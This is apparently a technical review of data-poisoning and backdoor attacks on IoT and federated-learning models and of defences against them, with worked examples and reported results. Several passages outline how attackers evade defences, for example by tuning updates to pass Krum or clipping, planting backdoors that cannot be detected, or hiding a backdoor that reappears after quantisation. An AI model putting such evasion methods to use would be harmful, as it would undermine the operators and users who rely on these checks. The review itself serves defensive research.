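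An attacker can respond to clipping by scaling each malicious update to exactly the permitted length. To get past Krum, the attacker starts with the update that would best plant the backdoor and moves it towards the honest average until Krum accepts it. FLAME is harder to evade because the update must point in roughly the same direction as honest updates, be as long as the clipping allows and still work after noise is added.

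The researchers tested these attacks with 20 participants on the same kind of photographs. Their proposed defence adds a second stage, in which the server fine-tunes the combined model on 2,000 clean images (4% of the training data, and slightly less than one participant holds). The table shows how many malicious participants were needed to break each defence, first alone and then with fine-tuning. The last two columns describe the combined defence with the number of malicious participants that broke it, or with eight if it never broke.

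| First stage | Needed alone | Needed with fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 27% | 76.0% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79.1% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 14% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 36% | 79.6% |

Median of means divides the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. A single attacker also defeated fine-tuning when it was the only defence.

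Three of the combinations held even with eight malicious participants out of 20, a much better result than any single rule achieved. They also held when the data were uneven, with attack success rates of 13% for FLAME, 20% for Krum and 38% for Multi-Metrics, but accuracy dropped to between 70% and 74%. With even data and eight attackers, an undefended model had an accuracy of 84.6%, and the combinations lowered accuracy by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points.

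Some of these results count as the defence holding only by a lenient standard. The researchers appear to count a defence as broken only when the attack succeeds at least half the time. By that standard, a defence would hold even if a backdoor hid 36% of attacks from a smart-home detector, although an attacker whose first attempt was detected could simply try again.

The attacker also seems to have adapted only to the first stage. The researchers argue that the best attack on the first stage is also the best attack on both, because it deviates as much as the filter allows. That would be true if only deviation mattered, but Guo and colleagues made backdoors last through later training by choosing which neurons to put them in. A backdoor of that kind might survive fine-tuning without deviating much, though nobody has tried one against the combined defence.

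### Defences built for IoT traffic

*Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (PeerJ Computer Science, 2025) describes AGAT-FL, a defence for intrusion detection systems that learn from connected devices. The server builds a graph in which each participating device is a node, and links two devices if they communicate or have similar traffic. A graph attention network, a model that learns how much weight to give each of a node's neighbours, turns the graph into trust scores, which the server uses as weights when it averages the updates.

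A second check rejects any update that is too far from earlier legitimate ones. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. The server can replace a rejected update with the device's last accepted one.

Trust also changes from round to round:

new trust = old trust · exp(−λ · ‖update − average update‖²)

The constant λ sets how quickly trust falls. Suppose λ = 1, an ordinary household's updates are always 0.5 from the average, and an honest but unusual household's updates are always 1.0 from it. Each round multiplies the first household's trust by 0.78 and the second's by 0.37. After ten rounds, the unusual household has about 1/1,800 of the ordinary household's trust. Under the formula alone, trust cannot recover.

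The researchers had a similar problem when an honest participant's sudden but legitimate rise in traffic looked like a backdoor attack, so they adjusted the rejection threshold. They also acknowledge that the method may penalise new devices without a history, and that the distance check assumes honest updates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which may not hold when the data is uneven.

The AGAT-FL experiments simulated backdoors, flipped labels, altered updates and groups of fake participants on two sets of IoT traffic. AGAT-FL reached an accuracy of 94.0% on N-BaIoT and 91.0% on CIC-ToN-IoT, compared with 89.2% and 86.7% for plain averaging. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from resisting attacks, because the paper reports the same 91.0% without any attack in a separate test on CIC-ToN-IoT. In that test, accuracy fell to 79.5% under the strongest input changes tried.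 The paper reports no attack success rate, so a backdoor could have survived in the model without affecting these scores. None of the attackers adapted to the trust scores, and the comparison leaves out Krum, the median and FLTrust.

AGAT-FL took 13% to 16% longer per round than plain averaging. It rejected 22% of updates on one dataset and 28% on the other, which the paper describes as a reduction in communication. But the server can measure an update's distance only after receiving it, so the device has already used the bandwidth to send it. The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected updates were malicious.

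*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the central server with a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. Six computers belonging to three organisations keep the record and run the checks. Each participant adds random noise to its model before sending it. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it harder to work out what data the model was trained on.

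The computers then take the next-to-last layer of each model, which holds its most refined features, and compress it with an autoencoder, a network that learns short summaries. They score each summary's similarity to the current shared model's summary, split the scores into two groups, and average only the models in the larger group.

When the data were evenly divided and 8 of 20 participants were malicious, honest models mostly scored above 0.8 and malicious ones below 0.6. With uneven data the honest scores fell by about 0.1, which narrowed the gap. The method always forms two groups, so it discards some honest participants in every round when nobody is attacking.

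Phan and colleagues tested PenTiDef against flipped labels, scaled-up models, a backdoor, artificially generated data and two attacks designed to defeat Krum and the median. They used one dataset of industrial IoT traffic and another, from 2018, that does not come from IoT devices. With uneven data and eight attackers, the backdoor attack cut the detection score to about 0.5 without a defence. PenTiDef kept it at 0.92 on both datasets, slightly ahead of FLARE and FedCC, two earlier defences that also inspect the next-to-last layer. FLARE did better in some other tests, such as the Krum attack on the 2018 data, where it scored 0.92 and PenTiDef scored 0.89.

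A backdoor that halves the detection score would be easy to notice, so this is a weak test for hidden behaviour. The trigger was a high average value across a traffic record's features, which ordinary records may also have. Again, the evaluation reports no attack success rate. The attacks on Krum and the median are adapted to those defences but not to PenTiDef, and the researchers leave adaptive and colluding attackers to future work. An attacker could add the similarity score to the malicious model's training penalty, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with other measures of how unusual a model looks.

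The measured drawbacks are modest. The noise lowered the scores by about 0.01 and slowed early training. Training took 1,988 seconds on the 2018 data, compared with 2,460 for FedCC and 3,907 for FLARE, but there is no figure for plain averaging. Adding a record to the blockchain took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on average and about two seconds at worst. Phan and colleagues estimated how much data participants would send instead of measuring it. Each participant uploads one full model per round, as in ordinary federated learning, plus a small amount of extra information.

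The blockchain is useful after an attack because it records who submitted which model and when. Neither this record nor a valid signature shows whether a model is malicious.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

Nearly all of these defences compare individual updates, but secure aggregation is designed to hide those updates from the server to protect privacy. An update can reveal information about its training data, such as whether the data included a particular example. In a smart home, that could expose which devices a household owns or when it uses them.

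In one common design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three gateways have changes of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.3 for one parameter. The first and second agree on 5, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 7. They send 0.2 + 5 + 2 = 7.2, 0.3 − 5 + 7 = 2.3 and −0.3 − 2 − 7 = −9.3. The server adds the three values and gets 0.2, the correct total, but learns nothing about any single change. It can therefore compute the average but not the median, Krum's distances, FLAME's clusters or FLTrust's scores.

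Clipping is easier to combine with keeping individual updates secret. Each participant can clip its own update before masking it, but a hijacked gateway would skip that step. According to *Hammer and Anvil*, participants can show that their update is within the limit with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The server can also add noise to the combined model or fine-tune it on clean data without seeing individual updates.

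Median of means might also be adapted, although the paper doesn't propose this. The server could run secure aggregation separately within each group and take the median of the group averages. Smaller groups would protect better against attackers but provide less privacy.

These defences did worst against adaptive attackers. Clipping with fine-tuning failed when four of the 20 participants were malicious, and median of means with fine-tuning failed when two were. The three combinations that held all require access to individual updates. An operator who uses secure aggregation therefore has to rely more on keeping hijacked gateways out.

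PenTiDef instead shows every model to the computers that run the blockchain, protected only by the added noise. It is unclear how much protection the noise gives. In the standard formula that Phan and colleagues cite, the noise level follows from the desired degree of privacy, but in their system each participant draws a new level at random between 0 and 0.2 in every round. When the draw is close to zero, the participant sends its model almost unprotected.

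## Checking devices and data before training

An operator can also try to keep bad data out of training by checking the readings and the devices that supply them. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a regulator that installs gas sensors around factories and trains a model on their readings to learn how emissions affect air quality. To see what each check proves, suppose that one of these sensors, on a factory fence, reports 80 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre at 10:00.

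### What a device can prove about a reading

Secure boot checks the sensor's software at startup. A small program that nobody can overwrite verifies the manufacturer's signature on the next program before starting it, and that program does the same for the one after it. The signed software may still contain the manufacturer's own backdoor, and secure boot doesn't stop an intruder who breaks into the software once it is running.

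Some devices also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can record which software has run. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, give the rule for updating the record:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The digest is the fingerprint of the software to be recorded, and ‖ joins it to the old value. Malware can add to the record or reset it, but it can't set the record to a chosen value because that would require reversing H.

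Remote attestation lets a server check a device's software from a distance. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The server sends the sensor a new random number. A protected part of the sensor's processor computes an answer from that number, the contents of the program memory and a secret key. The server then compares the answer with the one the correct software would give. Malware can't replay an old answer because the random number has changed.

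Malware can still try to dodge the measurement by moving to a part of memory that the processor has already covered. The traditional remedy is to stop everything else on the device until the measurement is complete. A method called SMARM instead divides the memory into n blocks, measures them in a secret random order and pauses other tasks for only one block at a time. If the malware jumps to a random block before each step, it escapes that step with probability 1 − 1/n and the whole measurement with probability

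(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37%

when n is large. Seven measurements in a row reduce this to just under 0.1%.

Attestation shows the sensor's state only at the moment of the check. If the server checked it at 9:55, malware could have arrived by 10:00. Owners also often leave the job of comparing a device's answer with the expected one to the cloud service that manages their devices, and an attacker who controlled such a service, as at GL.iNet, could approve any device. In the design by Hsu and colleagues, the cloud service gathers answers from many devices but needs the owner's authorisation to access them.

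*Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) closes the time gap with a proof of execution. The protected part of the processor takes a fingerprint of the program memory, blocks interruptions while the sensing program runs, and signs the result together with the fingerprint. A valid proof means the expected code produced the 10:00 reading. The system, SLAPP, also keeps a fingerprint of the stored readings, so malware can't alter them before training without invalidating the proof. Another proof covers the trained model.

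In the researchers' tests, SLAPP detected when an attacker altered the stored readings before training or the trained model afterwards. It could therefore stop a hijacked participant from editing its update, even if the attacker controlled most participants. However, the researchers assume that the sensing and training code has no exploitable bugs, and they exclude tampering with the hardware or its surroundings. The server also needs access to each model to check its proof, so SLAPP doesn't combine easily with secure aggregation.

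The sensor's signature then protects the reading on its way to the regulator. The signing key can come from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations differ from chip to chip. A provenance record stores where the reading came from and what happened to it.

| Check | What a pass means for the 10:00 reading | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The sensor started with signed software | The signed software has a backdoor, or someone broke in later |
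| Remote attestation | The program memory matched the expected software when checked | The expected software has a backdoor, or malware arrived later |
| Proof of execution | The expected code produced the reading | The code has a backdoor, or someone tampered with the sensor or the air around it |
| Signature | The reading came from this sensor and nobody changed it on the way | The sensor signed a false reading |
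| Provenance record | The device, firmware version, place and time are known | The origin is right but the reading is misleading |

The factory's managers can get poisoned data past all of these checks without touching the sensors. In the example by Baracaldo and colleagues, the managers release a harmful chemical next to the sensors when they expect the city's air to be very good. The sensors report the chemical accurately, and the model learns not to associate it with bad air.

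Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Trust Foundation Models*, criticise trusting a device by default once it has proved its identity. They propose using a large model to monitor devices continuously, learning each one's normal behaviour from its logs, readings and traffic. But an attacker could try to poison this model too, because it would learn from the devices it monitors.

### The cost on small hardware

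The researchers ran both SMARM attestation and SLAPP proofs on the same development board, so the two can be compared directly. The board has a 110 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 processor, a type common in low-cost devices.

| Operation | Time | Energy | Protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attestation measurement | 0.49 s | 145 mJ | 576 bytes to store the block order |
| Proof for one energy reading | 0.68 s | not reported | 17.4 KB of flash, 4.7 KB of RAM |
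| Proof for one round of training | 3.8 s | not reported | the same |

The attestation figures are for blocks of 1,024 bytes. With blocks twice that size, a task that should have run 100 or 1,000 times a second ran at about 55% to 65% of its normal rate. Blocks of 64 bytes do not slow other tasks but need 13 KB of protected memory to store their order. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon cut the memory needed to 16 bytes by calculating the order during the measurement, but a measurement then takes 4.2 seconds and uses 1.2 joules.

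Seven measurements an hour would use about 8.9 kilojoules a year, most of the energy in an AA battery. The figure covers the whole development board, so a finished product would probably use less. Many battery-powered sensors would have enough energy for a daily check, but malware could then operate for up to 24 hours between checks.

A proof took 0.68 seconds, most of it spent computing the fingerprint of the program memory. That is fast enough for a meter that reports once an hour, but a fitness watch that takes 50 readings a second would need one proof for a whole batch of readings. With signatures designed to resist quantum computers, a proof took about 20 seconds. The training test used only 120 energy readings and a network of eight units, but it still blocked all other tasks on the device for about three seconds.

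Many older devices have no protected memory. A server can check these devices by timing their replies, because malware that redirects the measurement to a clean copy of the software delays the reply slightly. Hsu and colleagues consider the timing assumptions behind this method too strong for today's IoT networks.

### Checking the readings themselves

Checks on the data can catch some attacks that device checks miss, such as a factory manipulating the air around an uncompromised sensor. The simplest check is to look for outliers. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reports that suitable filters can detect poisoning examples in the training data.

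An isolation forest is a popular outlier detector that needs no labels. It cuts the data at random places until every example is alone, and repeats this many times. Unusual examples need fewer cuts. Take four readings of 20, 21, 22 and 60. A random cut between 20 and 60 has a 95% chance of falling above 22, which isolates the 60 at once. On average the 60 needs 1.05 cuts and the 21 needs 2.97. The forest turns these averages into a score:

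s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x))/c(n))

E(h(x)) is the average number of cuts for example x, and c(n) is the number expected in a random tree with n examples, which is 2.17 when n is 4. Higher scores are more suspicious. The 60 scores 0.71 and the 21 scores 0.39. Real data has many features, so each cut uses one feature chosen at random.

An attacker can lower the score by sending more false readings. Twenty readings near 60 each score lower than a single one would, because it takes many cuts to separate them. The attacker can also choose false values that are ordinary on their own and wrong only for that time and place.

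Comparing nearby sensors can expose such values. If four neighbours of the fence sensor report 22, 24, 25 and 27, the median of all five is 25, and the reading of 80 stands out. But factory emissions are local, so a filter that discards the 80 may remove the pollution the regulator wanted to measure. Agreement among the sensors also proves little if all five have the same backdoor.

Physical constraints make it possible to check sensors against each other even when they measure different things. Suppose a transformer delivers 60 kilowatt-hours to a street in an hour, the cables lose 2, and the household meters report a total of 52. Because 6 kilowatt-hours are missing, the operator can tell that something is wrong, but not which meter is responsible. An attacker who controls two meters can avoid detection by lowering one reading and raising the other by the same amount, which leaves the total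 unchanged.

### Measuring what each source does to the model

The method by Baracaldo and colleagues judges all data from one source together, by its effect on the model. The operator groups the training data by a trusted part of the provenance record, such as the device, the factory or the firmware version. For each group, the operator trains one model with the group and one without it, and tests both on examples known to be clean:

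effect = accuracy without the group − accuracy with the group

Removing clean data also changes accuracy a little, so the researchers first measure that change on trusted data. They discard a group if its effect exceeds the average change by more than one standard deviation. In an invented example, removing a clean device changes accuracy by −0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the threshold is 0.5 points. Removing device 7 raises accuracy from 88% to 93%, an effect of 5 points, so they discard its data.

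This threshold would be too low for a large fleet. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of clean devices would exceed it by chance. The operator can raise the threshold, but would then miss more poisoned devices. One device among thousands also barely affects the model, so the researchers suggest testing each device against 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups at a time and averaging several trials.

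They tested the method on support vector machines with simulated devices. With 300 trusted examples, it improved accuracy even when seven of ten devices were compromised. In another test it needed at least 100 trusted examples to help at all.

An operator without trusted data has to test the models on data from the same devices, and the test of each source must leave out that source's own data. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows why with an example in which poisoning moved the boundary between two classes from its correct position at 0 to 2.84. Removing the compromised source from training brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the test still contained the source's false examples. When the researchers removed those too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, which exposed the source.

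Two compromised devices can still hide each other's poisoned data. In a simulation from the 2018 paper, removing device A's poisoned data lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, because the test data included false examples from device B that agreed with the poisoned model. The researchers suggest rechecking the other devices whenever one turns out to be poisoned. For 1,000 devices, this could raise the number of checks from 1,000 to about a million. Even in tests without collusion, the version of the defence that uses no trusted data no longer helped once 25% of the data was poisoned.

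Backdoors are a more basic problem for this method because it checks for lower accuracy on clean examples, and a well-made backdoor barely reduces that accuracy. The drop in the BadNets digit experiments was well below the threshold that exposed device 7. Baracaldo and colleagues tested two attacks, both meant to lower accuracy in general, so their results provide little evidence about whether the method can detect hidden triggers.

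The provenance record still helps an operator remove the affected data once a compromise is known. Grouping devices by firmware version would put all those with the same factory backdoor together, if the record identifies the real firmware behind each brand name. However, *FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues, 2025) describes accurate provenance data as often impractical on devices with limited resources.

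### FLIFRA: local filters and reputations

FLIFRA, the system that Anley and colleagues propose, combines a data check with a check on participants' past behaviour. Each participant in federated learning runs an isolation forest on its own data, discards the most suspicious examples and trains on the rest. The server then gives each update u a score S according to its distance from the median update, and uses S to revise the participant's reputation R:

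S = 1 − (distance of u from the median) / (largest distance of any update)

new R = α·R + (1 − α)·S

The constant α determines how much the past counts. When averaging, the server ignores participants with a reputation below a cut-off and weights the others in proportion to their reputations.

The local filter is useful only when a camera has been compromised but the gateway it connects through has not. The filter always removes a fixed share of the data, so it discards the most unusual examples even when nobody is attacking.

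The reputation rule has weaknesses too. The participant farthest from the median always gets S = 0, even if everyone is honest. With α = 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.5 (invented values), if an unusual household is farthest every time, its updates stop counting after four rounds. A malicious participant with a reputation of 1 still has at least 0.8 after one bad round. The server would therefore include its update at close to full weight, which could be enough for Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, which replaces the shared model in one round.

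Anley and colleagues tested FLIFRA on three sets of network traffic, of which only BoT-IoT simulates connected devices. They divided the data unevenly among participants and made 10% to 40% of them malicious. Their attacker fully controls some participants and wants to lower accuracy and plant a backdoor, but they don't specify how the malicious participants altered their data in the simulation. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, when 40% of participants were malicious. WeiDetect is an earlier defence that tests each update on trusted data.

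| Dataset | Plain averaging | Krum | Reputation only | WeiDetect | FLIFRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 94.9 |
| BoT-IoT | 82.7 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 |

Reputation accounts for most of the gain over plain averaging, and the local filter adds another 2.6 to 3.5 points. The paper doesn't report an attack success rate, so a backdoor could have survived at any of these scores.

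The local filter's reported error rates seem inconsistent. When set to remove 1% of the examples, it caught about 85% of the poisoning with less than 1% false alarms. At 5%, it caught over 95% with less than 3% false alarms. If these rates count training examples, the first result requires that at most 1.2% of the data was poisoned, and the second that more than 2% was. The two results may come from different attack scenarios, or the rates may count something other than examples.

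Each training round took 2.2 to 2.3 minutes with FLIFRA, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 with plain averaging. FLIFRA needed 39 or 40 rounds instead of 50 to 57, which Anley and colleagues say offsets the slower rounds, but its total training time (rounds multiplied by minutes per round) was still 21% to 47% longer. They don't name the hardware or report memory or energy use, so it is unclear whether an ordinary home router could run the filter.

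### Telling poisoning from drift

Clean data also shifts as sensors age, seasons change and people replace their appliances. *A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (Alotaibi, 2025) places sensor drift at the natural end of a scale and poisoning at the malicious end. A filter can measure only how far the readings have moved, not the intent behind the change. According to Alfous and Kuniyilh, poisoned measurements are hard to distinguish from natural drift.

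Even a good test produces many false alarms when most devices are not compromised. Suppose an operator tests 100,000 sensors a day, 100 of which are compromised, and the test detects 90 of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

At a rate of 1%, investigators would examine about 12 sensors for every compromised one they found. Requiring an alarm on three days in a row would remove most false alarms caused by random noise but few caused by drift, because a worn sensor gives wrong readings every day.

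An attacker can also keep changes within the range the operator allows for sensor ageing. If the filter accepts changes of up to 2% a month, an attacker who adds 2% every month can raise the readings by 27% in a year without setting off an alarm. Comparing each month with the original calibration instead of the previous month would catch this, but it would also flag sensors that have drifted with age.

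Comparing devices can help identify why their readings shifted. Wear usually affects sensors at different speeds, while a change in the weather affects all sensors in an area, whatever their make. If every sensor of one brand shifts on the same night and neighbouring sensors from other brands do not, the likely cause is new software, and the provenance record should show whether the manufacturer released an update that day. A matching release narrows the search but doesn't rule out an attack, because the manufacturer's update could contain the backdoor.

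A technician can establish whether a sensor is wrong by comparing its readings with those of a reference instrument. If it is wrong, the operator should exclude its recent data from training, whatever the cause. A worn sensor then needs recalibration, but if the sensor was hijacked, the operator has reason to inspect every other device with the same firmware.

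## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained model

Excluding a hijacked sensor's data from future training doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. Suppose a company that protects smart homes uses a classifier to sort traffic into "normal" and four kinds of attack. The company then discovers that some of the cameras that supplied the training data were compromised. It has to find out whether the classifier contains a backdoor and, if so, remove it.

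### Looking for the backdoor

Activation clustering uses the trained model to search the training data for poisoned examples. According to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), a poisoned network gives ordinary and triggered examples the same answer for different reasons, and the difference shows in its internal activity. The company runs every training example labelled "normal" through the network and records the activity of the last hidden layer. It compresses each record to a few numbers, sorts the records into two groups by similarity, and repeats the process for the other classes.

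The sorting produces two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the company needs a rule for deciding whether the data is poisoned. If 1,000 windows split into 950 and 50, the small group might be poisoned, while a split of 600 and 400 might only reflect the difference between day and night. Another rule uses the silhouette score, but the scores of clean and poisoned data overlap. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images scored higher than sets with triggered images. That was a hard test, because the triggers exploited natural weaknesses of normally trained models. The method also did badly against Chathoth and Lee's attack on traffic detectors.

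Trigger reconstruction examines the model instead of the data. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, dates from 2019. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, write the changed input as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

where δ is a pattern and the mask m sets how much of each input value the pattern replaces. The search starts from a random guess and adjusts m and δ step by step to make the mask small while still getting the chosen answer. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so that class should need an unusually small change. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the test for "unusually small":

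index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. An index above 2 signals a backdoor. Suppose the changes have sizes of 12 for the company's "normal" class and 40, 44, 46 and 52 for its four attack classes. The median is 44, the distances from it are 32, 4, 0, 2 and 8, and the MAD is 4. The index for "normal" is 32/(1.4826 × 4), or 5.4, so "normal" is probably the target of a backdoor.

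This test cannot work for the many intrusion detection systems that have only two classes, "normal" and "attack". Two sizes are always equally far from their median, so the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. The operator would have to compare the sizes with those from a model they trust instead.

The search can also go wrong when a model has many classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case where the reconstructed "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can get stuck, too, and miss the simple patch triggers it was designed to find.

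### Removing it

Pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, on the theory that they respond only to the trigger. The operator then usually trains the model a little further to recover lost accuracy. The theory fails if the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, as Guo and colleagues' persistent backdoors do. Pruning may also delete neurons that respond to a rare attack if the clean examples don't include it.

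Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to make the model stop responding to the trigger. This worked for most of the backdoors that Li, Bhagoji and colleagues planted in image classifiers.

Unlearning is more targeted. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes it as adding the reconstructed trigger to clean examples, keeping their true labels and training the model on them. The company in the example would need recordings of real attacks for this. The trigger already makes the model answer "normal", so training it on normal traffic with the trigger added would teach it nothing. If the reconstruction is wrong, the real trigger may keep working.

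| Method | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Internal activity | The training data, including any poisoned examples |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights, to compute gradients | Some clean examples |
| Pruning | Weights | Clean examples that cover rare cases |
| Fine-tuning | Weights and training software | Clean examples, usually with labels |
| Unlearning | Weights and training software | Clean labelled examples and a correct reconstruction |

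A company that trains its own model centrally can try all five methods. In federated learning, the server has the weights but no training data, so it can't use activation clustering, though each gateway could run it locally. A factory that buys sensors with a built-in model often has only a compiled file and must ask the supplier to run the checks.

Clean data is harder to get than access to the model. Activation clustering is the only one of the five methods that works without verified data, as Zhong and colleagues note. To get clean data for the other four, an operator can record traffic in its own laboratory, provided the devices have no factory backdoor.

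### How researchers test these defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most didn't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. The papers mostly tested against old attacks with visible triggers and false labels.

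The researchers then ran their own comparison of about 15 defences, using five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets. It included 2,798 successful runs and took more than 170 days of computing time. The table shows average percentages for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Defence | Attack success, 1% poisoned | Accuracy, 1% poisoned | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
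| Spectral Signatures (filters training data) | 63.5 | 57.9 | 69.1 |
| NAD (fine-tunes with a second model as guide) | 33.2 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| I-BAU (unlearning) | 24.6 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Metasift (filters data before training) | 22.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |

None of these defences would satisfy an operator, because those that stopped more attacks also did more damage to the model, even when there was no attack to stop. On ImageNet-1K, however, only Metasift worked. It cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%, while the others either failed to stop the attack or ruined the model. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on another.

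When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Three defences failed to finish within ten hours in some tests. Detection tools such as Neural Cleanse found BadNets backdoors in several set-ups but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack of the kind that suits a hijacked camera.

The researchers used every defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what some defences can do. They also tested only images. An operator who wants to know whether a defence protects its traffic detector will have to test the defence on two copies of the model, one with a planted backdoor and one without.

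### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better testing can't solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays another company to train a classifier. They prove that the company can plant a backdoor that the client cannot find in any realistic amount of computing time, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their two constructions hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

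One kind of backdoor works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some readings, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Someone who can only send inputs and see answers can't find an input that reveals the backdoor without forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checker, because it isn't hidden.

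The other construction withstands an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. The main one has a single hidden layer with random weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ, and only the output weights wᵢ are trained:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The attacker, here the company that trains the model, draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose two hidden units have output weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and cosines of 0.8 and −0.2. The sum is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, so the answer is positive. With the key added, the sum is about −0.34 and the answer flips. Telling these weights from honest random ones would require solving a problem that underlies lattice-based cryptography. Verifying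 that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would not reveal the backdoor, because the company tampered only with the random numbers. The client could protect itself by supplying those numbers.

The proof doesn't depend on what the data describes, so it also applies to models trained on sensor readings. It assumes that the attacker trains the model, as a malicious supplier could, so a scan that finds nothing does not prove that a purchased model is clean. A hijacked camera that only supplies data doesn't choose the network's random weights or add a signature checker, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning are probably detectable. They also haven't proved the stronger result for deep networks that go through ordinary training after their random start.

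Such a backdoor would also be difficult to use on a real sensor, because every digit of the signature must arrive intact and noise or rounding would spoil it. The researchers say that error-correcting codes could make the signature more robust. Malware that changes the model's final input would avoid this problem.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can recover the rule a poisoned model uses to recognise its trigger. If false labels alone can teach a model which inputs contain the trigger, the same training procedure can teach a defender's model the same rule. The defender needs full access and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko confirmed this pattern in experiments on four language models.

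The examples are hard to get. An operator who has just discovered an attack may have recordings of it, but one who only suspects a backdoor has none. The proof also covers only reconstructing a trigger, not detecting a backdoor. It may not extend to clean-label attacks, where the information about the trigger enters through the inputs.

A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. More noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be removed using only queries to the model, if the correct answers have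 a suitable mathematical structure. It is unclear whether the categories in device traffic have such a structure.

### Checking the version that devices run

A model often changes again between inspection and use. Training normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number, but small devices have little memory and may not support such numbers. Developers therefore round the weights to 8 bits or fewer, which is called quantisation. If the rounding step is 0.01, every weight between 0.115 and 0.125 becomes 0.12.

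*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) showed how an attacker can hide a backdoor in the rounding that converts a model's weights to lower precision. The attacker first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor. Further training then removes the backdoor from the full-precision model but keeps each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The full-precision model therefore gives correct answers in tests, even with the trigger present. Rounding the weights produces the same values as it would have before the further training, so the backdoor returns.

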